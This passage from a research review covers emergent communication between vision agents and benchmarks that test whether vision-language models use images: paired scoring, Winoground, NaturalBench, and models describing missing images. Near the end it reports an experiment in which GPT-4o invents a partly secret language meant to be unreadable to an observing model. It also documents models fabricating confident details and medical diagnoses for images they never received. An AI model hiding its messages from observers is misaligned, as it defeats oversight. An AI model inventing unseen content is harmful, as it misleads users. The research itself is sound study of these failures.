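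A more likely explanation is that the noise entered at different stages. Bouchacourt and Baroni gave their agents random numbers in place of embeddings. Dessì and colleagues used noise images, which the visual network had to process first, and Mahaut and colleagues also describe their noise as a replacement for real images. If the visual network gives nearly the same embedding to every noise image, the agents have almost no differences to communicate, whatever code they use.

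Dessì and colleagues have some evidence for this. They rebuilt the kind of agent that Bouchacourt and Baroni had studied, with a pretrained ResNet-50, and tested it on noise pictures. Even without augmentation, it scored 0.8%, exactly chance. But they had also raised the number of candidates from 2 to 128, and the agents won only 31% of rounds with real photographs, so the agents' code was already weak. With augmentation, the same kind of agent scored 3.6% on noise, so augmentation does not always lower the score.

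Kouwenhoven and colleagues print their noise as pictures but do not state whether DINOv2 processed it. If they used random embeddings, there is no reason to expect the penalty to stop the agents from succeeding, because an agent that preserves the differences between embeddings will also preserve the differences between lists of random numbers. This is consistent with their measurements, in which sender and receiver agreed more on noise with the penalty (0.54) than without it (0.43). If DINOv2 did process the noise, its embeddings must have kept some differences between pictures of static, and training on pairs from the same category may have taught the agents to use such fine differences.

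None of the three groups varied these conditions one at a time. A controlled test would give the same agents noise both as pictures and as embeddings, with 2 candidates and with many. Until someone runs it, chance performance on noise by agents with frozen encoders could be due to the encoder as much as to the code.

### Reading the messages from outside

More recent work has begun to examine the messages directly. *SimSiam Naming Game* (2024), an early example, replaces the reward for a correct guess with training that aligns the two agents' representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a simple classifier predicted an image's class more accurately from the resulting messages than from those of referential or reconstruction games.

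Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, tried to turn messages back into pictures. They trained agents with a frozen DINOv2 encoder to pick a COCO photograph out of 128, using messages of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256. They then fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pairs of photographs and messages. They gave it messages about 5,000 new photographs and compared each generated picture with the original.

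| Input to the generator | Similarity to original (DINOv2) | Similarity to original (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.438 | 0.726 |
| Agents' messages | 0.247 | 0.638 |
| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 |

By either measure, the messages improved on random symbols by more than half as much as captions did. This is good evidence that the messages are not an arbitrary hash. A receiver that can compute a hash can use it to identify a photograph, but a generator cannot use it to work out what a new photograph looks like. The test does not rule out a low-level code, because a generator could also learn that a certain symbol means a dark picture with a bright patch. Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the symbols preserve the object, the layout or the texture.

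They also criticise topographic similarity because 81.5% of pairs of photographs whose messages differed by one symbol were visually dissimilar. But they counted a pair as similar only if it was among the most similar 1% of all pairs, so 99% of random pairs would be dissimilar too. Pairs with nearly identical messages were therefore about 18 times as likely as random pairs to be similar, and the code had more structure than the criticism suggests.

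Game accuracy depended heavily on which photographs the receiver had to choose from. With the same agents and messages, the receiver picked the target out of 32 photographs 98.8% of the time when the others were random, and 71.4% of the time when they were the photographs most similar to the target.

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, asked what agents can share when they see differently. Their agents had no common reward, and each saw a slightly different crop of a photograph, sometimes mirrored. One agent proposed a sequence of five symbols for the photograph, and the other tended to accept the sequence if it fitted its own view better than the one it would have chosen.

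| Encoders | RSA between encoders | RSA between agents' messages | RSA between messages and other agent's encoder | Correct image found among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 75.5% |
| Large and small DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 35.5% |

Agents with different encoders shared fewer sequences than agents with identical ones, even though one might hope that they would have to fall back on concepts because they can't rely on the quirks of either encoder. Agents with the two sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer, though each sequence covered an equally narrow range of pictures. Agents with DINOv2 and MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, shared even fewer sequences, and those sequences covered a more varied mix of objects.

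In every pairing, the agents' messages resembled each other far more than they reflected the similarities between images in either encoder's representations. Messages can also agree while conveying little about the images. When Ochiai and colleagues made agents accept every proposal, the RSA between their messages was still 0.77, but the agents used only three or four different sequences for all 5,000 test photographs.

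## Paired images and missing images in tests of vision-language models

Researchers have to decode agents' messages, but vision-language models answer in ordinary words, so researchers can ask them directly about a chosen detail. A model may still answer correctly about one picture by relying on the wording of the question or on some other part of the picture. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about two pictures that need different answers, or by asking it without the picture.

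### Scoring by pair

Suppose a test asks "Is the dog facing left?" about 100 photographs, and 80 of the dogs face left. A model that always answers "yes" scores 80% without using the photographs. Now suppose every question comes with two photographs, one with the dog facing left and one with it facing right. The same model gets one answer right in every pair, so it scores 50% if each photograph counts separately and 0% if it must get both right to earn a point.

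Scoring by pair also lowers the score expected from random guessing from 50% to 25%, because both answers must be correct. If each item has two questions as well as two images, and a point requires all four answers to be correct, the expected score falls to 6.25%. The choice between scoring by pair and by photograph matters most for models that detect some details and miss others. A model that answers correctly for both photographs in 40 of 100 pairs, and answers "yes" to both in the other 60, scores 70% by photograph but only 40% by pair.

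Together, the two scores reveal how often a model repeats itself. When there are two possible answers, a model that gives both photographs the same answer gets exactly one of them right. If *a* is the accuracy by photograph and *q* the accuracy by pair, the share of pairs with a repeated answer is

2(*a* − *q*),

which is 2(0.7 − 0.4), or 60%, in this example.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models that match images with text. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that treats a caption as an unordered list of words cannot tell the two captions apart.

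The model gives every combination of a caption *C* and an image *I* a matching score *s*(*C*, *I*). Caption *C*₀ belongs to image *I*₀ and *C*₁ to *I*₁. The model earns the *text score* if it prefers the right caption for each image:

*s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁).

It earns the *image score* if it prefers the right image for each caption:

*s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀).

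The *group score* requires both. These made-up matching scores earn one but not the other:

| | Image of a mug in grass | Image of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Caption "mug in grass" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Caption "grass in mug" | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The model gives each image a higher match score with its own caption than with the other caption, so it gets the text score. But it gives both captions a higher match score with the second image, so it gets neither the image score nor the group score.

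A model that assigned matching scores at random would earn the text score 25% of the time, and likewise the image score. The group score requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest of the four matching scores. Six pairs are equally likely to take the top two places, so the chance level is 16.7%.

Crowdworkers reached 89.5% for text, 88.5% for images and 85.5% for the group score. The best results from any model in 2022 were 38%, 20.5% and 14.5%, and CLIP scored 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. Scores below chance are possible because a model that rates the same image higher for either caption gets zero, while random guessing is sometimes correct. When both images came from the same series of photographs, most models had a group score of 0%.

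Winoground items can also be hard for reasons other than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) sorts the items by what they require. Some captions fit both images unless one also sees the alternative caption. CLIP's image and group scores were zero on the 38 items in which an important detail is small, blurred or hidden. Other items require outside knowledge, such as the fact that lizards are cold-blooded. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

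Diwan and colleagues were left with 171 items that test little besides word order. These items were hard too, so the objection explains only part of the failure. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for items whose captions don't really rearrange the same meanings, such as those that play on idioms.

Models with similar Winoground scores can also differ greatly in ability. When the models had to find an image's caption among all 800, CLIP ranked the right one in its top ten 78.4% of the time. LXMERT, an older model trained on far fewer images, did so 15.6% of the time. CLIP often found the right item but could not tell which of its two captions matched the image.

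### Images that look alike to CLIP

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that CLIP might confuse. They collected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP embeddings but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 embeddings, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*. They then wrote 300 simple questions about visible differences within 150 pairs, such as which way a dog is facing.

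People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25% on average. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people. The results are from the winter of 2023–24, and the models are long out of date.

The questions fell into nine types, including direction, number and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues tested newer and larger versions of CLIP on 15 pairs of each type. The average score rose from 19.3% for an original CLIP model to 39.3% for the best version, but larger models and more data clearly helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. Two vision-language models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, though nine types is a small sample for a correlation.

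An experiment that changed the model's visual features gives better evidence that the encoder caused some of the errors. Adding features from DINOv2 improved the model's answers about the pairs. When too large a share of the features came from DINOv2, the model became worse at following instructions, but alternating DINOv2's features with the original encoder's avoided this.

The pairs can't be used to estimate how often CLIP misses a visible difference, because Tong and colleagues chose them for their similar embeddings. A similarity of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the embeddings lack the difference, which may be present but too small for the language model to have learned to use.

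### Two questions about two photographs

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies paired scoring to ordinary photographs on a larger scale. Researchers found pairs of photographs that CLIP and similar models matched to the wrong captions, then had ChatGPT write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs. They kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. The main English set has 7,600 question-image combinations.

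Older benchmarks showed the need for a set like *NaturalBench*. One includes questions about whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting, and the answer is "yes" 97.5% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, without images, on half the questions and answers from each of six benchmarks. On the other half, it did far better than chance, and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the images. On *NaturalBench*, it did no better than chance.

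The last column of this table applies the formula 2(*a* − *q*) to the published scores.

| | Single answers | Both images right | All four answers right | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
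| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | about 6% |

LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer for both images in 59% of pairs. Randomly scattered errors would have led to the same answer in only 43%, so the model's answers tended not to reflect the difference between the images. o3, released in 2025, gave the same answer in 25% of pairs, compared with 24% expected from random errors, so its remaining errors look like ordinary mistakes about individual photographs.

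Models also detected more of the difference between paired images than their answers showed. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave each answer for each image, then shifted the threshold so that it had to answer differently for the two. The share of questions with both images right rose from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65% to 94% for GPT-4o. Guessing would now give 50% instead of 25%, but that accounts for only part of the rise. LLaVA-1.5 usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the image where "yes" was correct, even when it answered "yes" to both.

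### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

Photographs in a natural pair differ in many ways. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had more control in *Vision Language Models are Biased* because they altered one detail of each well-known subject. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth to mammals, and added or removed stars, stripes, chess pieces and rows of game boards. They asked five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count these features.

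The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the number that was right for the unaltered version. They were right about the number of legs on the altered birds 1% of the time. The perfect score on the unaltered pictures was weak evidence that they were counting, since a model can recognise a chicken and recall that chickens have two legs.

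A model that answers from memory still uses the image, since it has to recognize the chicken to know which number to recall. Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues masked the background and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the picture. Both results suggest that cues to the subject's identity prompt the remembered answer. But some errors may have a simpler cause, because a model that overlooks a dog's fifth leg will also answer "four". Comparing images with added parts to images with removed parts could separate the two explanations, since overlooking a part can't make a model count too many.

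Newer models do much better on these pictures. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 questions from the same benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, GPT-6 Luna 50.8% and Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. All three are smaller than their developers' strongest models, and with only 128 questions, each score could easily be off by several points.

Zhang and colleagues also edited Qwen's weights to build in the gains from two aids, a finer view of the image and a procedure for counting. The finer view raised its score to 78.4%, and adding the procedure raised it to 91.1%. Most of the gain came from the counting procedure, so the model could probably already see many of the details it had miscounted. However, the developers chose both aids partly using other questions from this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of altered pictures.

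### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The opposite approach is to remove the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any images. They call a response a *mirage* if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

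The models described missing images in specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis in each of five medical fields. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the error more understandable, but software can produce the same situation when an upload fails. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than when programs called them directly, though mentioning an attachment removed most of this advantage.

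### Benchmark scores without images

A model that invents an image can still give the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. On average, accuracy without visual input was 70% to 80% of accuracy with it. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on three of the benchmarks. The last two columns concern a filter that removes questions models can answer without images.

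| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Questions left after filtering | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% |

The ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro without the images. But the questions have four options, so random guessing would reach 33% of GPT-5.1's original accuracy. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept 45%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

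The filter, called B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of each of the three benchmarks. Some of those questions surely did require the image. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time, so the filter would delete more than half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered from the text alone.

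The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because it keeps only questions that every model failed without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering. Filtering changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks.

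With the images removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt said they were missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention this. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without this notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the notice also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, developers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess will miss some.

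Questions can contain a lot of information about their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the result shows a flaw in the benchmark more than a weakness in the radiologists. It also doesn't show that the leading models used the same patterns in the questions.

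### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much a model loses in training by ignoring images. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores images has an average loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

which is the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known.

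If the answer to a question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always shows which answer is correct, ignoring the image adds only 0.29 bits to a model's lowest possible average loss. With balanced pairs, where "yes" and "no" are equally common, it adds a full bit, so training on them penalises a model more than three times as heavily for ignoring the image.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on examples with their proper images, its rate of mirages on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

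### Mirages in internal activations

Models may also answer this way when they do have an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected that the image was missing. They reworded each question four times and looked for cases where a small rewording changed the label. The probes then had to distinguish answers to nearly identical questions about the same image.

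Across three benchmarks combined, simple probes of the models' activations were right 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 64.9% and 52.2%, so the activations contained some information that the words did not, but not much. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 91.8% and 77.4%. These scores may be partly inflated because the labels came from comparing the same two conditions.

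The labels are also uncertain, because a model that uses a normal X-ray may give the same answer it would have given without one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only a stand-in for what the model did.

They propose that mirages have two causes. With *textual biases*, the model answers from the question and ignores visual information. With *spurious images*, it forms an internal representation of something it has not seen and answers from that. As evidence, they cite that probes usually worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans in which the wording gives few clues to the answer. On VQA-RAD, Ovis was less confident of the right answer when given the actual question than when given only "What is the answer?" On the other two benchmarks, it was more confident when given the actual question.

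Of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, 98% seemed impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other sets. But 99% of the VQA-RAD questions that did not produce mirages also seemed impossible to answer without it, so the 98% figure reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. If mirages had two distinct causes, training separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not might have improved the results, but it did not.

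Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, cleaning up the wording of questions would prevent only the first kind of mirage. The probes detected no signal in the image encoders, so any invented image would probably arise in the language model.

### Which test detects which failure

A model can go wrong by answering from the question's wording or from an irrelevant property of the image. Imagine three models asked whether a picture contains a cow. One always answers "yes", one answers "yes" when it detects grass, and one answers "yes" when it detects a cow.

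| Test | Always "yes" | Detects grass | Detects cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, and a beach without a cow | One right | Both right | Both right |
| Cow on grass, and grass without a cow | One right | One right | Both right |
| Cow on grass, then no image | Same answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |

A model that ignores the image will fail any pair whose correct answers are opposite. A pair reveals that a model is using grass to detect cows only if the grass is the same in both pictures or is misleading, as when an editor puts new backgrounds behind an object. The pairs in Winoground and NaturalBench look similar but are not matched in every respect, so a model could pass some of them by using an irrelevant difference. Removing the image doesn't distinguish a model that relies on grass from one that recognizes cows, because both models' answers change.

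If a model gives the same answer when the image is removed, the wording of the question was enough to produce that answer, but the model may still have used the image when it was there. Similarly, someone who knows that dogs have four legs can say so with their eyes closed, but may still look when their eyes are open. Altered images are a better test of whether the model relies on the wording, because what they show conflicts with what the model expects.

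A *blank image* is an image input that depicts nothing. It tests whether the model detects missing content, not just a missing attachment. Ahmed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions about blank images and about real but wrong ones. A separate model judged whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question, and somewhat overcounted such cases. The trained column gives the average for four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to decline to answer.

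| Image shown | Original model | Trained to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of the same kind, such as another X-ray | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |

The original model made fewer unsupported claims about wrong images than about blank ones, so its answers did depend on the image. A test with blank images alone would have made it look less dependent on images than it was. After training, most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind. Detecting these mismatches requires checking the specific content the question asks about, whereas a photograph of a street can be rejected simply because it isn't an X-ray. A drawback of the training was that the model also declined to answer 14.8% of questions with the correct image, up from 2.6%.

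A model can succeed on blank images through a shortcut, by recognising a black picture without checking whether the picture fits the question. The model learned this shortcut when Ahmed and colleagues trained it to decline only for blank images. It made no unsupported claims about blank images, but still made unsupported claims for 91.6% of wrong images.

A *noise image* contains brightness, contrast and fine detail but depicts nothing. If a model gives different answers for a blank image and for noise, the difference must come from low-level features. The test is more informative if the noise has the same average colour and the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the original photograph. If the model then repeats its original answer for the noise but not for the blank image, it may have been using those properties of the photograph. If it repeats the answer for both, the answer more likely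 came from the wording of the question. An answer that differs from the original is harder to interpret because, as with the communicating agents, the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the model.

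## Whether people and models share the concepts they communicate with

A model's answers can depend on an image as they should even if the model groups things differently than people do. For example, a person and a model might both call dogs and cats "animals", while the model's concept of an animal also includes cages. Researchers look for such mismatches by comparing which images people and models treat as similar, and by testing whether people and models can interpret each other's descriptions.

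### Picking the odd one out

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, without being told which properties matter. Given a green lizard, a dog and a leaf, most people would presumably reject the leaf, but someone who went by colour would reject the dog. For a model, researchers use its embeddings to calculate the similarity of each pair, and count the image left out of the most similar pair as the model's choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) measures agreement as the share of triplets in which the model's choice matches the human one, which would be 33% for random guessing.

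For *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects, and simulated 20 million choices for the network VGG-16. They then looked for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that would explain each set of choices. Every object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension. If *y*ᵢ is the list of weights for object *i*, the probability that *i* and *j* go together, leaving *k* out, is

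exp(*y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) / [exp(*y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) + exp(*y*ᵢ · *y*ₖ) + exp(*y*ⱼ · *y*ₖ)].

Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "green", and people's weights are 2 and 1 for the lizard, 2 and 0 for the dog, and 0 and 1 for the leaf. The dot products are 4 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf, so people should reject the leaf as the odd one out 94% of the time. Suppose a network has the same dimensions but reverses their importance, with weights of 1 and 2 for the lizard, 1 and 0 for the dog, and 0 and 2 for the leaf. It would reject the dog 94% of the time, even though it also represents "animal".

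The human choices yielded 68 dimensions, and the network's choices yielded 70. Two raters sorted the dimensions into visual (such as round or green), semantic (such as food or technology), mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from people. Semantic dimensions dominated the human choices, while visual and mixed ones dominated the network's. Four other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP.

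Dimensions that seemed to match also differed in detail. The animal dimension derived from people's choices gave animals consistently high weights. The network's animal dimension gave some animals very low weights and gave high weights to cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets in which the network and people picked the same odd one out but used different dimensions to do so. Agreement about the odd one out is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

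The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. A person judging similarity can decide that the kind of object matters more than its colour, but the similarities computed from a network may, as with RSA, be dominated by features that hardly affect its answers. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people also rely mostly on visual properties when they recognise an object rather than compare it with others.

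How closely a model appears to agree with people also depends on which layer is compared. Mahner and colleagues used the layer just before the output, which matched people best in VGG-16. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement with people peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images with text. Comparing only late layers could make these transformers look less human-like than they are.

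Other comparisons are more favourable to networks. *MAME*, a study of metamers (different images that look the same to people), reports that networks match people well on high-level features but not in low-level processing. One suggested reason is that the first filters of a ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss gradual changes across the image. This is compatible with Mahner and colleagues' result, since a network may compute a high-level feature much as people do and still give it less weight. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different networks learn a common set of dimensions. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these with little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 dimensions to account for 95% of VGG-16's match with human judgements, so predicting brain activity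 may require fewer dimensions than predicting what people consider alike.

### Training encoders on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to train vision models to represent similarity between images more as people do. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they first built a "teacher" model to predict them, fitting a simple transformation of a large SigLIP encoder's embeddings to the odd-one-out data, including how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices, where people's own inconsistency sets a limit of about 66.7%. They then used the teacher to choose the odd one out in triplets of ImageNet photographs, two from one broad cluster and one from another, and fine-tuned other encoders until their similarities gave roughly the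 same probabilities as the teacher's.

To test the result, they collected new choices from 473 people at three levels of detail. The table gives the range across encoders.

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

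The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can exceed this rate without understanding anything better than people do. For example, if 62% of people chose the same image in every triplet, a model that always chose that image would score 100%.

Before training, the worst encoder did little better than guessing on broad categories. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. When the encoders had to learn each class from a single labelled photograph, accuracy also improved in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset. On natural photographs chosen because they mislead models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. These gains suggest that the new grouping affects how well a classifier can use the embeddings, as well as how they score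 on similarity tests.

Language training alone had not produced this grouping. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better encoders had before they were fine-tuned, but worse than the fine-tuned ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements may differ between people and cultures, and that their method ignores context. Someone thinking about camouflage, for example, could sensibly put the lizard with the leaf. Conversation depends on such shifts, which a fixed set of similarities can't represent.

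### Captions that work better for a machine

In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) tested understanding directly. Each of their 1,872 items had ten frames from the same video scene, often nearly identical, and a caption for one of them. A CLIP model chose the frame that best matched the caption. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

People who had seen all ten frames wrote the human captions, describing what set the target apart, such as a blue backpack that was hardly visible. The machine captions came from ClipCap, which feeds a CLIP image embedding into the language model GPT-2 and received only the target. Its captions were half as long, and many were vague or odd, like one about a water bottle with a dog in it.

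The retriever nevertheless found the right frame 27.9% of the time from machine captions but only 17.4% of the time from human ones. Even a version that other researchers had adapted and trained for this task had found it only 22.3% of the time from human captions.

Dessì and colleagues tested whether the machine captions only helped to rule out frames from much earlier or later in the scene. They kept just the target and its nearest neighbours, and the retriever still scored 48.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

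They then gave people the same task on 1,044 items, half of which the retriever had got right from the machine caption.

| | Human captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The 50% results from how the researchers selected the items, so the fair figure for the retriever is the earlier 27.9%. The 12.8% is probably slightly better than chance, given the number of answers, but it means the captions were almost useless to people.

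Ordinary English can carry this extra information because the retriever only compares scores. Suppose a caption mentions a kitchen, and neither of two frames shows one. A person would find the caption wrong for both and have to guess. But if the caption's similarity is 0.21 to the first frame and 0.20 to the second, the retriever picks the first. This choice is right whenever the small difference that led the captioner to write "kitchen" also raises the score. The word then signals some property of the embedding, regardless of what it means in English.

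Parts of the result may have simpler explanations. CLIP handles long sentences with negations and comparisons poorly, which could explain its low score on human captions even if the machine captions contain no hidden signal. People's failure is also unsurprising. A plain caption such as "a man in a kitchen" would fit all ten frames, so people might do no better with captions by human writers who had seen only the target. Dessì and colleagues did not run that comparison. The retriever's success with neighbouring frames still needs explaining.

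This most likely worked because the captioner and the retriever both used CLIP image encoders. Any quirk in how CLIP represents a frame could influence both the caption and the retriever's choice. Dessì and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they tested only one such pair. Testing a retriever built on an unrelated encoder would show whether the cues are common to machine captions or specific to CLIP.

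Newer models write descriptions that people can use, at least when the images are easy to tell apart. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe one of ten made-up flags in up to five words. People picked the right flag 85% of the time, and another copy of GPT-4o 97% of the time. The flags differ far more than the neighbouring video frames in the 2022 test, so finer distinctions might still bring out signals that only a model can use.

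### Invented languages

Carmeli and colleagues mainly studied what happens when vision-language models have a reason to abandon ordinary English. They told a sender to invent a language that a receiver would understand and an observer would not. The receiver either got the sender's vocabulary or invented its own from the same ten images, while the observer tried to read the message as normal language. The table shows how often each chose the right image when GPT-4o was the sender. Guessing would give 10%.

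| Receiver or observer | Flags | Everyday photographs | Geometric scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the vocabulary | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, with its own vocabulary | 71% | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, as observer | 53% | 48% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL, given the vocabulary | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL, with its own vocabulary | 43% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL, as observer | 27% | 13% | 18% |

Two copies of GPT-4o could often interpret each other's messages without exchanging a vocabulary, presumably because they tend to invent similar words for similar things. Qwen2-VL, a model from another developer, mostly couldn't do this, but it did well when given the vocabulary. The language was only partly secret, since an uninformed GPT-4o could interpret about half of the messages about flags and photographs.

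Fifteen people tried to read messages about the made-up flags without a vocabulary. They were right 31% of the time with the secret language and 43% with a language designed for brevity, in which each message was a single word. GPT-4o scored 53% and 71% under the same conditions. The human participants never saw the vocabulary, so these scores don't show whether they could have learned it.

A language that outsiders find hard to understand can still describe what the images depict. One model invented the word "Twinstar" for a flag with two green stars on stripes. Another began its code for a baseball player with "Hum", for "human". These words look stranger than ClipCap's captions but seem closer to human concepts. However, the models supplied these definitions themselves, and a model may not use a word as it defined it. One way to check would be to change only the stars on the flag and see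 whether the model still uses "Twinstar".

### Two people with different maps

Two people can mean different things even when they use ordinary words for familiar objects. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested whether vision-language models detect such misunderstandings, using 128 recorded conversations in which one person guided another along a route. Each had a map that the other couldn't see, and the maps differed slightly. If the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one, they may take "the parked van" to mean different vans without either noticing.

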